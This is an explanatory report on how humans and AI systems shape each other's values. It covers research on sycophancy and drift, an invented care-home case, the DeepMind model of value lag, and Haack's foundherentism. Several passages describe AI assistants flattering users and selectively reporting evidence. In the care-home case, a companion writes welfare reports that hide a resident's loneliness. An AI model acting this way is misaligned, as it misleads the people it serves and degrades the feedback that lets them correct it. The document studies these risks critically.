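# Lived experience and consequences as a check on values that humans and AI form together

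## When humans and AI shape each other's values, what could check the result?

Value alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. On a simple picture of that work, human values stand still while engineers bring the system into line with them. After reviewing 172 papers in the field, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, defined alignment instead as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, and they noted that the agents' actions may shape how human values develop. Co-evolved values are the values that people and AI systems hold after each has repeatedly influenced the other. (An AI system "holds" a value, in this sense, when its outputs regularly favour it, whatever does or does not go on inside.)

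If people and their AI systems come to agree about how to live, they may have found something good, or they may only have influenced each other. One possible outside check on these co-evolved values is what people experience when they live by them, such as pain, relief, frustration or satisfaction. Experience used as evidence about values is called experiential input. Whether it can serve as a check depends on how experience bears on values, which is an old philosophical question, and on how far AI can alter the experience or the reports of it.

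### Two directions of influence

People influence AI mainly through training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then adjust it. They often do this by using human ratings of its answers to train a second model, the preference model, whose scores serve as the reward. Developers now also train on synthetic text generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback remains central. Human feedback has two known weaknesses. Raters can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and most ratings capture what people like in the short term.

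AI also influences people's values, through advice and through framing, meaning which considerations an answer includes and which it leaves out. The effect can outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found shifts in 53 participants' moral ratings that were still there two weeks later. People whose views an assistant has shifted can then influence AI by rating the assistant's answers or writing the text that trains its successor.

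Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, report data on how AI may influence users and how users' ratings may influence AI. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgement to the assistant made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. But when the researchers tested this step by using a standard preference model to pick among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the rate of problematic answers changed little. They also measured potential for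 harm more than harm itself, and they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track users over months.

### Drift in long interactions

Research on whether small influences add up to drift is young, and much of it is still conceptual. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework and reports no experiment. It defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state that a person would not normally reach alone. In the proposed mechanism, people's existing beliefs shape what they ask, people offload mental effort onto the system and tend to trust its replies, and the system tailors those replies to them. Over many rounds, the range of questions narrows and confidence grows even without new information.

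None of this requires false answers, because a fluent, accurate reply that suits the person can still change which alternatives they consider. Someone who grows more certain while talking with an assistant also carries that certainty into their family, where it can lower the standard of proof for relatives who never use one. But Lopez-Lopez and colleagues do not treat drift as harmful in itself, since some of it is learning.

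*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) also offers a conceptual account, built around an imagined scene. An exhausted user tells an assistant that they do not want to write a report due in the morning. The assistant sympathises but keeps returning to the report, and eventually points out that the user is still there, arguing. The user gives in, finishes the report, feels proud and shares the good news. In Yao's account, each reply stays in the conversation and shapes the next one, so the assistant's earlier interpretations of the user accumulate and the current message constrains the output less and less. The assistant treats the user's refusal as a reason to look for an easier way to write the report, and the user's pleasure afterwards confirms the interpretation that overrode the refusal.

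Yao makes the stronger claim that drift can slow but never reverse while the conversation continues. No measurements support this claim, which assumes that the system selects whatever keeps the user talking. The more modest and useful point is that a person can become more satisfied with an assistant while it becomes less responsive to what they say. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for long-run studies that track how people search, verify and act as well as what they believe. In the meantime, simulations fill some of the gap. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), for example, models how human values and the value models in personal assistants change together.

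### An invented example: the care home

In an invented case, a care home introduces an AI companion that chats with residents, reminds them to take their medicines and answers messages from relatives. The supplier adjusts it using ratings from staff and families. Staff notice that residents who talk to it ring the bell less. A daughter asks it whether she should feel guilty about visiting less often. It answers that frequent visits can undermine an older person's self-reliance, which comforts her, and she rates the answer highly. After two years, the companion has replaced most family visits. Staff, families and the companion now agree that the arrangement respects residents' independence.

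Nobody in the story lied or meant harm, and they may be right. Four things could be evidence that they are wrong: the residents' loneliness, failing health and complaints, and the families' regret.

Agreement counts for more when the parties reach it independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's comparison with testimony in court, where several agreeing witnesses can settle a case that none of them could settle alone. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each of two witnesses gets it right 70% of the time. If they testify separately and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability is 70%. If both would have given the same answer whatever had happened, it stays at the initial 50%.

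In the care home, the assistant's answers follow the ratings that staff and families gave it, and their opinions partly follow its answers. How strongly their agreement supports the arrangement therefore depends on how likely they would have been to agree if it had been bad for residents. If they would have agreed anyway, their agreement is almost no evidence that the arrangement is good, but it is not evidence that the arrangement is bad either. People learn most of what they know about caring for others from one another, and a belief can be true even when the way it was formed gives reason to doubt it.

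### Coherence and the isolation objection

Staff and families could reply that their view is coherent as well as shared. Coherence is the degree to which judgements and principles fit and support one another. Lewis calls a set of claims coherent when the rest of the set, taken together, makes each claim more probable. The care home's view does well by this standard. Staff and families believe that residents value independence, that frequent visits breed reliance, and that residents with a companion ask for less help, and each of these claims makes the others more believable.

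The best-known method in ethics for reaching such a fit is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971. A person adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. The daughter at first feels that leaving her mother alone at Christmas is wrong, but she also accepts the principle that one should respect an old person's independence. After some thought she decides that the feeling was only guilt, so she drops the judgement and keeps the principle.

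According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted only considered judgements to enter the process. People form these when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the result. That would exclude the judgement of a son who saves a two-hour drive by not visiting. A calm, well-informed niece who lives abroad and could not visit anyway would qualify even if she took her opinion straight from the assistant, because Rawls's conditions concern a person's state when judging, not where the judgement came from.

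Judging values only by how well they fit together faces an old objection from the theory of knowledge. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by their coherence with other beliefs. The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs can be highly coherent and still be out of touch with the world, because coherence is a relation inside the system. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the complaint as coherentism's neglect of sensory experience, which is not itself a belief. In ethics, the parallel objection is that a set of value judgements can fit together perfectly and have no connection to how anyone's life goes. A related objection is that rival systems can be equally coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one over another. For example, staff, families and a differently trained assistant at a second care home could agree, just as coherently, that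 respect for residents demands frequent visits.

A care home resident's misery makes the home's outlook less coherent only if somebody notices it, and only until somebody explains it. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist of the 1980s, held that unexplained anomalies lower a system's coherence, but he meant anomalies in what the system's holders believe. If a woman cries at night and the staff record that she is "settling in", her crying no longer counts as an anomaly, even if the explanation is wrong.

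Most coherentists have conceded something to the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the influential ones, including BonJour, give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. A weaker position is that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some independent justification but cannot create justification from nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* considers this position too weak to count as coherentism.

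Defenders of reflective equilibrium have proposed a similar safeguard. Catherine Elgin gives some priority to the judgements people started with, because their later judgements may support one another only because people ignored whatever counted against them. In the care home, this would give some weight back to the daughter's first feeling about Christmas. It helps less with a nurse who joins in the third year and forms their first thoughts about visiting in conversation with the assistant.

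Norman Daniels's safeguard requires that the background theories people use to support their principles rest on judgements other than the ones that already support those principles. Suppose the staff defend their principle with a theory that old people thrive when they manage alone, and their only ground for the theory is their conviction that independence is good for residents. Daniels's constraint rules out this defence because the theory adds no support beyond that conviction. It would not rule out a case in which the staff had two logically separate grounds but had picked up both from the assistant.

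### Two kinds of independence

That last case shows why "independent evidence" needs two definitions. An experience is inferentially independent if nobody derived it from the values it is used to test. An experience or a report is causally independent if the AI whose influence is in question did not produce or shape it. Testing values against evidence derived from them is circular, because the conclusion is already among the premises. An AI's influence is causal, and it can be harmless or ruin the evidence, depending on where it enters.

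Suppose the AI companion encourages a resident to stop using his walking frame for the sake of self-reliance, and he falls and hurts his hip. The pain is not causally independent of the advice, which led to the fall. But he feels the pain directly and does not infer it from an opinion about self-reliance. The pain can count against the advice because the advice caused it, whereas pain from another cause would be weak evidence about the advice.

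Now suppose the companion writes the weekly welfare report, which describes the man as content and increasingly self-reliant. Here the companion influences the record of what happened. The report is evidence of his welfare only if it would have been different had he been doing badly. An AI-written report can meet that condition, and one that reproduces his own words may be quite informative.

Inferential independence can fail even when no AI is involved. A nurse who infers that a resident must be happy because residents value their independence has not observed whether he is. His hip pain is not inferred from that belief, but it still has to be interpreted. Someone determined to keep the belief can decide that the pain is worth enduring for freedom, and ruling that out requires further beliefs about what hip pain is worth enduring for. Susan Haack's foundherentism, which holds that experience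 and mutual support among beliefs jointly justify a belief, is one attempt to explain how experience can count when its bearing depends on other beliefs.

The four kinds of evidence against the care home differ in how well they meet the two conditions. Failing health is the hardest for the assistant to explain away, because a bathroom scale shows lost weight regardless of what anyone believes about visiting. But this evidence is slow to appear and ambiguous, since people in care homes decline for many reasons. Linking the decline to the arrangement would require a comparison with similar residents who still have visitors. Loneliness is more direct evidence, but the companion may relieve the feeling without meeting the need behind it, or may lead a resident to call it something else. A complaint has to reach somebody, and in this home many messages to relatives pass through the assistant.

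A family's regret would be hard to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice, because the family had endorsed the arrangement. But that regret may come after the resident has died. Sharma and colleagues found similar regret on a smaller scale. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant had drafted, then told the assistant that the words had not been their own and that they should have trusted their intuition. These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average, while conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, mostly without noticing, received more than average. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify the first group. They could also count only the regret that users typed into the same conversation, so the figures leave out anyone who was sorry later and did not go back to say so.

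## What does feedback from the world do in a mathematical model of value change?

A fall or a complaint can correct the care home's outlook only if it changes the views of the people who hold it. It is hard to judge from a story how much of this feedback a group needs, or how far the group drifts with too little. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind built a small mathematical model of the problem. In the model, each person has an assistant that keeps its own picture of their values.

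### The equations

The model treats values as positions on numerical scales. In the care home, one scale could run from −1 (company matters most) to 1 (independence matters most). V is the position of a person, such as the daughter who asked about her visits. M is the position that her assistant's model of her assigns to her. E is the position that would work best under current conditions, and it moves when conditions change. As her mother grows frailer, for example, E moves towards company. Two equations give the rates of change of V and M:

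V′ = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

M′ = L(V − M)

Each bracket is a distance, and the number in front of it sets how much of that distance closes in one time step. The assistant pulls the person towards its model of them with strength a. The person learns from the world with strength w, by living with their values, seeing how things go and shifting towards what would have gone better. The assistant updates its model of the person at speed L. It learns about E only through the person, because M moves only towards V.

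Tomašev and colleagues call the parameter *a* "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more when it sticks closely to their values, and that this trust gives it influence. In the equations, *a* measures only the assistant's influence. Their finding that strong alignment does harm therefore means that a strong pull towards a person's past values does harm.

### No feedback

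If w is zero, the person learns nothing from the world. Multiplying the first equation by L and the second by a, then adding them, gives L·V′ + a·M′ = 0. The quantity L·V + a·M therefore never changes. Meanwhile V and M move towards each other until they meet, and the meeting point has to be

(L·V₀ + a·M₀)/(L + a),

where V₀ and M₀ are the starting positions.

Suppose the daughter starts at −0.4, leaning towards company, while her assistant's model of her starts at 0.6 because its earlier users were mostly families who praised independence. If a and L are both 0.1, they meet halfway, at 0.1. If a is 0.3 and L stays at 0.1, they meet at 0.35, three quarters of the way from her starting point to the assistant's. The expression for the meeting point doesn't include E, so they would end up at the same point whether her mother was thriving alone or desperately lonely.

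### Weak feedback

If E is constant, any feedback from the world changes the outcome. Whenever w is above zero, the only point at which V and M can both stop changing is E. But E changes over time, and the model shows how far a person lags behind it.

Suppose E moves in one direction at a steady speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed. For M to do so, the second equation requires it to trail V by v/L. The assistant therefore pulls the person backwards with force a·v/L, and learning from the world has to overcome that pull as well as keep up with E. This requires a distance between E and V of

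(a + L)v/(L·w).

The same lag can be written as (1 + a/L) · v/w, where v/w is the lag for a person under no AI influence and 1 + a/L is the factor by which the assistant multiplies it. At the paper's default settings (a and L both 0.1, w 0.05, v 0.002), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without AI influence. If w falls to 0.01, the lag with the assistant rises to 0.4. An assistant that updates quickly adds much less lag. With L at 1 and the other settings at their defaults, the total is 0.044.

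These figures apply when E drifts steadily. In most of the simulations E wanders at random, and the paper calls the steady-drift lag a lower bound on the error in that case. The bound holds if E drifts steadily with noise added. But if E has no preferred direction, it often doubles back, and a person can trail it by much less than the steady-drift lag.

### Filtered feedback

So far, the person has learned from E directly. An appendix to the paper drops that assumption because people increasingly learn about the world through AI. A share r of what the person takes to be feedback echoes the assistant's model, so the person learns from (1 − r)E + r·M. In the care home, this could happen if the companion wrote the weekly welfare report to match what it thought the family believed. The variable r therefore measures how much of the feedback lacks causal independence.

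Filtering weakens learning from the world to (1 − r)w and strengthens the assistant's pull to a + r·w. The paper plots the resulting lag without writing out a formula. The formula below, and the worked figures throughout this section, are this report's own calculations from the paper's equations:

lag = (a + r·w + L)v / (L(1 − r)w)

The table also gives the paper's score for how well a person's values serve them. The score is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the person's values and E, so a perfect fit scores 1.

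| Case | w | r | Lag behind E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| AI influence, direct feedback | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| AI influence, weak feedback | 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Half the feedback is an echo | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Nine tenths is an echo | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| All of it is an echo | 0.05 | 1 | No bound | Falls towards 0 |

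Moderate filtering does little harm here, and most of the damage occurs near the end of the range. An echo is also somewhat worse than missing feedback. When r is 0.8, learning from the world is as strong as in the weak-feedback row, but the lag is 0.48 instead of 0.40 because the echo adds to the assistant's pull.

The distance between the person and the assistant's model is v/L, or 0.02, in all of the first five rows, and depends on neither w nor r. A developer who checked only whether the assistant matched its user would find an equally close match whether the lag was 0.04 or 0.98.

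A chatbot can echo a user's opinion without saying anything false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires while discussing a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports on one. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever report best supports the opinion, whether or not it is true. When the chatbot did this in every round, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. Which answer they reached depended on the opinion they had voiced first, just as the starting point decides the outcome in the DeepMind model when w is zero.

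Chandra and colleagues then allowed the chatbot to report only true evidence. Fewer users went wrong, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, because the sycophantic one could select the evidence that suited them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A welfare report could likewise mislead the care home's families by mentioning every cheerful afternoon and leaving out the nights.

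### Shocks and trust in the simulations

The simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* follow 1,000 user-AI pairs on 60 value scales, 40 of which the whole society shares and 20 of which belong to subgroups. They add two forces to the equations: small random changes in each person's values, and a pull towards the average of their neighbours' values.

In one experiment, the researchers moved E suddenly by 0.8 and counted the steps until the population's average score returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the assistant's pull, a, grew. It slowed most sharply when a was above about 0.25 and L was below about 0.1, that is, when an influential assistant had an out-of-date picture of its user. In another experiment, E jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. The population recovered quickly when a was 0.1, but when a was 0.5, people stayed far from E for the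 rest of the run and kept using their assistants heavily.

The paper describes this second population as trapped and connects the result with value lock-in, the persistence of values after the conditions that suited them have gone. But the appendix proves that disturbances in the basic model always die out, so this population does recover, but slowly. If w is 0.05, L is 0.1 and E stays constant after its jump, a person moves halfway to the new E in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 steps with a at 0.1 and 80 steps with a at 0.5. If w then falls to 0.01, those 80 steps become more than 400. For someone whose mother has a few years left, a recovery that slow may be no better than none. Lock-in is permanent, however, only if w reaches zero.

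People keep using the assistants because, in the model, the probability that a person relies on the assistant depends on the distance between V and M, not on E. Trust therefore remains high even if the person and the assistant are wrong together, which the researchers call a trust trap. The trap matters more when people delegate tasks, because the assistant then acts on M, which is further out of date than the person's own values.

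In the model, sycophancy is a number s between 0 and 1 that hides part of the distance between V and M from the user. At the default settings, a user whose assistant's model of them is off by 0.5 would rely on the assistant about 29% of the time if they saw the whole discrepancy, and about 88% of the time with s at 0.9. This captures how flattery can hide an outdated model of the user, but not how it strengthens opinions, which Chandra and colleagues model. The simplified equations also keep the strength of the assistant's pull, a, constant however often the person uses the assistant. Someone who lost trust and nearly stopped using it would still be pulled just as strongly, so the model cannot show how much falling trust would reduce the assistant's influence on a person's values.

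As a remedy, the researchers propose an assistant whose influence weakens when its user is far from E. In their simulation, this works best if the assistant also updates faster at such times. Otherwise M stays near the old values and pulls the user back toward them once the assistant's influence returns. But the assistant would need to know how far its user is from E, and a way to measure that directly would largely solve the problem. The researchers concede that a real system would need a substitute signal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), by Kanwal and Tran, whose ideas the DeepMind researchers build on, notes that even the user's preferences and beliefs can only be observed indirectly.

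### Why feedback might weaken

The DeepMind model fixes w in advance, so each new experience moves people as strongly as the last. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead models people who become more confident over time. In this model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving noisy measurements of it and also learns from the AI's estimate, which is based partly on people's own estimates. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own evidence again and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

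The group settles on a false value with certainty if the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough (a trust of 1 means giving the other party's stated confidence full weight). Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while evidence arrives at a steady rate, so each new measurement counts for less than the one before. The group can therefore lock in a false value even though accurate feedback never stops. The result assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting, which seems too strong for a group whose measurements keep falling on the same side of its estimate.

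Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in a public dataset of more than 800,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of the three changes of model version they could study. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers treat this evidence as early, and a loss of variety does not show that people moved further from the truth.

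People may also stop gathering feedback because AI makes it unnecessary in the short run (in the DeepMind model's terms, w falls). *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour occasionally changes. People can investigate for themselves, which takes effort and often fails, or copy an AI that learns from the population's average. Copying has an advantage while many others investigate, so investigators switch to copying until that advantage is gone. About 58% of the population ends up with the right behaviour, the same as if nobody could copy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found this pattern in 1988 for people copying one another, and adding an AI that takes no effort to copy did not remove it.

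The result improved when people could check what they copied and investigate for themselves if it failed. It got worse when relying on the AI also weakened their ability to investigate. The improvement assumes that people can recognise a failure, which is easier when a recipe doesn't work than when they are mistaken about what a mother needs.

How far people's own effort would fall is uncertain. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which individual effort also produces knowledge that everyone can use. Shared knowledge collapses in that model only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties can prevent this. A care home that required a nurse to sit with each resident every week would keep w up even if the companion's reports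 seemed good enough.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, offer a broader set of equations linking human thinking, data quality and the capability of AI models. They argue that when people rely heavily on AI, AI output and human writing grow more alike while both drift away from the world. But their equations contain no variable for the state of the world, so the drift away from the world is their interpretation and isn't derived from the model.

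### What the model assumes about E

The DeepMind model's results depend mostly on E, which the researchers put in by hand. In the basic version, E moves independently of anything people believe, which makes it an ideal outside check. But people partly make the conditions they live in, so another version lets E drift towards the population's average values. If it drifts at the same rate at which people learn from it (0.05), then at the default settings E moves at a third of the speed that outside forces alone would give it, compared with half without AI influence. The paper calls this double stagnation, because people and institutions hold each other back.

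People's values also follow a slower E more closely. In that example, the lag behind E shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.03, so people's values score better only because the standard has moved towards them. A care home could produce the same effect by hiring only staff who liked its policy and admitting only families who agreed with it. Complaints would become rare, but residents might be no better off.

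The score rewards fitting in. In a society that punishes anyone who shelters a persecuted minority, E for a person trying to get by would be close to obedience, and those who resisted would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions and note that resisting social processes can be morally necessary. They also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish a change worth adapting to from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, where an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

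The care home has a less dramatic version of this problem. Each person in the model learns from what works for them. A son who has stopped making the two-hour drive may find that the new arrangement works very well for him, and that feedback is accurate about his own experience. His mother's loneliness affects his values only if he sees it and cares. A population of satisfied relatives could be exactly at its own E while the residents did badly.

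The model's assumptions also build in a pessimistic result about AI. Because M contains only a person's past values, any fixed amount of influence makes the steady lag worse, as the paper proves. An assistant that told the daughter her mother had stopped eating would bring her closer to E, but the basic equations have no term for that. They are also linear, so results about where such systems settle may not hold in a more realistic version. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models AI that alters what people say to one another. Opinions always settled when the alteration was linear, but when it was nonlinear, some individuals' opinions kept changing even though the average settled.

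Nobody has fitted the DeepMind equations to data on real people, so it is unknown how much misplaced value a lag of 0.08 represents, and a step could be a day or a year. Estimating w would mean following people over time and recording how far their values shift after things go badly. Even then, the shift would count as learning only if the bad experience was evidence against the value, which is an assumption built into the term w(E − V).

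## How can experience support a belief that also depends on other beliefs?

Whether a bad experience is evidence against a value depends on how experience supports beliefs in general. Susan Haack worked out an answer for beliefs about matters of fact in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993). She called it foundherentism, after the two theories she wanted to replace, foundationalism and coherentism.

Both theories address the same problem. People usually defend one belief by citing another. A nurse believes that a resident is lonely because she believes the resident was crying, and she believes that because she believes the sound came from the resident's room. If every belief needs support from another, the defence either never ends or returns to a belief already cited.

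Foundationalism ends the regress with basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs and support all the rest. Haack objected in Partisan Review (1995) that foundationalists cannot identify beliefs that rest on experience alone and are enough to support all the others. The nurse's belief that she heard a sound is fairly safe, but little follows from it. Her belief that she heard the resident crying would support more, but it depends on other beliefs about whose voice it was and what crying sounds like.

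Coherentism replaces the chain of justification with beliefs that support one another, which critics call arguing in a circle. Haack mainly objected that it leaves out experience, which is the isolation objection again. Laurence BonJour had tried to make room for experience by requiring a system of beliefs to include the belief that certain spontaneous beliefs, such as those formed by looking, are reliable. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) found this requirement ambiguous. If people need only believe that some of their beliefs come from experience, they could meet the requirement without observing anything. Care home staff could satisfy this version by believing that their views rest on close observation, even if nobody had checked on the residents for a month. If some beliefs must actually come from experience, justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs, so the theory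 is no longer coherentist. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) accepted the point and gave up coherentism.

Foundherentism keeps foundationalism's idea that experience must help justify any belief about the world, but it doesn't require any belief to rest on experience alone. It also keeps coherentism's idea that beliefs can support one another.

### A small crossword

Haack compares justifying a belief to solving a crossword puzzle. The clues stand for experience, and the entries already filled in stand for a person's other beliefs. According to the University of Southampton's *Justification*, an answer gains support from the answers that cross it, but a solver cannot write in just any words that fit the grid.

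Take a grid of three squares by three with a black square in the middle. Four words run around the edge, and each shares a corner letter with two others. The solver has thought of these candidates:

| Entry | Clue | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Top, across | Household pet | CAT, DOG |
| Left, down | Place to sleep | COT, BED |
| Right, down | Food container | TIN, CAN |
| Bottom, across | Number | ONE, TWO, SIX, TEN |

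No clue determines its entry by itself, but the entries share letters. The left-hand word ends where the bottom word begins, so if the left-hand word were BED, the bottom word would be a number starting with D. No candidate starts with D, so the left-hand word is COT. The top word therefore starts with C, so it is CAT. The right-hand word then starts with T, so it is TIN. The bottom word is TEN, the only candidate that starts with T and ends in N.

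CAT and COT now make each other more likely. To check that this is not a vicious circle, the solver can rub out CAT and ask what still supports COT. Its clue does, and so does the bottom row, where a number can start with T but not with D. COT therefore gives CAT some support that did not come from CAT. The T at the start of TIN adds almost nothing to the case for CAT, because with CAT rubbed out, the solver could not choose between TIN and CAN.

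The crossings alone would not determine these four words. DOG, DIM, GUN and MAN fit the same grid just as well, but only DOG answers its clue.

### The causal side and the evaluative side

In Haack's theory, how far a person is justified in believing something depends on why they believe it as well as on what they believe. The causal side of the theory covers the states that produce or sustain the belief and any that tend to weaken it. Some of these states are other beliefs, and the rest are experiences, which include perceptions, awareness of one's own state of mind and traces of memory. If one nurse believes that a resident is lonely because she sat with the resident last night, and another believes it because he assumes that all old people are lonely, only the first has much justification.

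The evaluative side concerns how well these causes support the belief, and judging that requires turning them into statements. For a belief, the statement is its content, which may be false. For an experience, the statement is that the person is in a certain state, for example that things look to them the way a nearby rabbit looks to normal eyes in good light. The philosopher Michael Tooley explains in his lecture notes, *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification*, that such a statement is always true, because only an experience the person has can help cause their belief. The person does not need to believe the statement or even think about it.

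Haack then applies three measures. Supportiveness is how strongly the evidence favours the belief, which depends on how well the two fit into one explanation and how little room the evidence leaves for rival beliefs. Independent security is how well justified the person's reasons are apart from the belief in question. Rubbing out CAT tested this. Comprehensiveness is how much of the relevant evidence the person has, like how many of the crossing answers a crossword solver has filled in.

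Haack uses an example to show how the measures work together. A man looks at a dog ten feet away and believes that it is a female corgi named Trixie who belongs to the Queen Mother. He may well be in the state a normal observer would be in when looking at Trixie. But if his belief depends on the assumption that he can recognise her on sight, and he has little reason to assume this, his evidence has low independent security. If he has no view about whether he can recognise her, his evidence is less comprehensive because it lacks something relevant. Either way, he has little justification for believing that the dog is Trixie, even if it is.

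### Clues in the care home

Suppose the woman who cries at night in the care home is the mother of the daughter who asked about her visits. The staff believe that the mother is settling in. In Haack's theory of individual justification, a clue is always a person's own experience, so different people have different clues. The mother's clue is how she feels at three in the morning, the night nurse's is the sound of crying, and the daughter's is the sight of a welfare report on her phone that describes her mother's week as restful.

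The nurse suspects that the mother is lonely. She also believes that the mother cries mostly on Sundays, when her daughter used to visit, and that the mother has stopped coming to lunch. These beliefs cross the first, and each has its own clue, such as the nurse's memory of last Sunday or the sight of an empty chair. Even without her suspicion, the nurse would have good reason to think that the chair was empty. The empty chair makes loneliness more likely, and loneliness would help explain why the chair was empty, so the two beliefs support each other as CAT and COT did.

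The staff's belief does worse on all three measures. Crying at night could easily have explanations other than settling in, especially if the mother arrived two years ago. The staff's main reason is that residents who seldom ring the bell are content. If they believe this only because they already think the arrangement works, it adds as little support as TIN did. Their evidence is also far from comprehensive, because nobody has asked the mother.

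### From facts to values

The belief that the mother is lonely is factual, but the belief that the arrangement is bad for her is a value judgement. Franco (2023) points out in *O funderentismo de Susan Haack e o duplo aspecto dos julgamentos morais* that *Evidence and Inquiry* deals only with empirical beliefs. Franco applies Haack's distinction between a mental state and its content to ethics, to explain how moral judgements are connected with motivation. She also argues that moral knowledge includes practical skill, such as knowing how to care for patients, and direct acquaintance with people. But she does not claim that experience supports moral judgements the way clues support crossword entries. Treating "the arrangement is bad for her" as such an entry therefore goes further than either Franco or Haack.

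Richard Boyd's "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) also gives experience a part in moral inquiry, without relying on Haack. Boyd compares moral inquiry with science. Scientists interpret observations through theories they already hold, but revise those theories when observations conflict with them. Boyd thinks people can learn about human goods in much the same way, because what is good for people depends on facts about what they need. If he is right, the judgement that the arrangement is bad for the mother is an empirical belief too, and the nurse's evidence bears on it directly.

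In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), Michael DePaul focuses more on the person who judges. Someone with a narrow experience of life could bring their judgements and principles into reflective equilibrium and still judge badly. He therefore wants people to seek experiences that may improve their capacity to judge, including novels and films. A weekend at the care home might change how the daughter hears the crying without giving her any new premise to argue from. Experience can also make judgement worse. A month of conversations with the companion might teach her to hear the same crying as a sign of settling in.

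### Can a bare experience justify anything?

A dilemma associated with the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars challenges the idea that an experience can be evidence for a belief. If an experience has content that can be true or false, it resembles a belief and needs justification itself. If it has no such content, it may cause a belief, as a blow to the head might, but it cannot be a reason for one.

Haack accepts that experience has no such content, so BonJour asked how it could justify any statement, and how anyone could tell which statement it justified. Haack describes an experience by what would normally cause it, such as a rabbit. But a person may have that experience without having the concept of a rabbit or knowing what rabbits look like. BonJour objected that Haack had stipulated the description without explaining how the experience supports it.

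Haack replied that the person does not have to believe the description, so they do not have to justify it. Someone without the concept of a rabbit has no belief about rabbits that could need support. She also argued that the description is not arbitrary, because it follows the way people ordinarily talk about evidence. For example, someone who claims to see a woodpecker might add that it is daylight and the tree is only ten feet away, or admit that the bird looks blurred without their contact lenses.

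Ryan (2000), in *The Foundherentist View of Justification by Experience*, defends Haack with a more detailed argument. When someone looks at a dog, features of the experience make it true that there seems to be a dog, and those same features are the person's evidence that there seems to be one. The person may then believe that they are perceiving a dog unless other evidence, such as poor light or a fever, overrides this. The experience supplies a true premise, and the person's other beliefs rule out the exceptions.

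The argument relies on the principle that people may trust how things seem when nothing counts against it. Ryan calls this principle a tautology because he thinks that having an experience just is having something show itself. That is unlikely to satisfy BonJour, who wanted to know what justifies moving from the character of an experience to a belief about the world. He suspected that people rely on a link between the two that they cannot put into words, and he admitted that he could not say what justifies relying on it.

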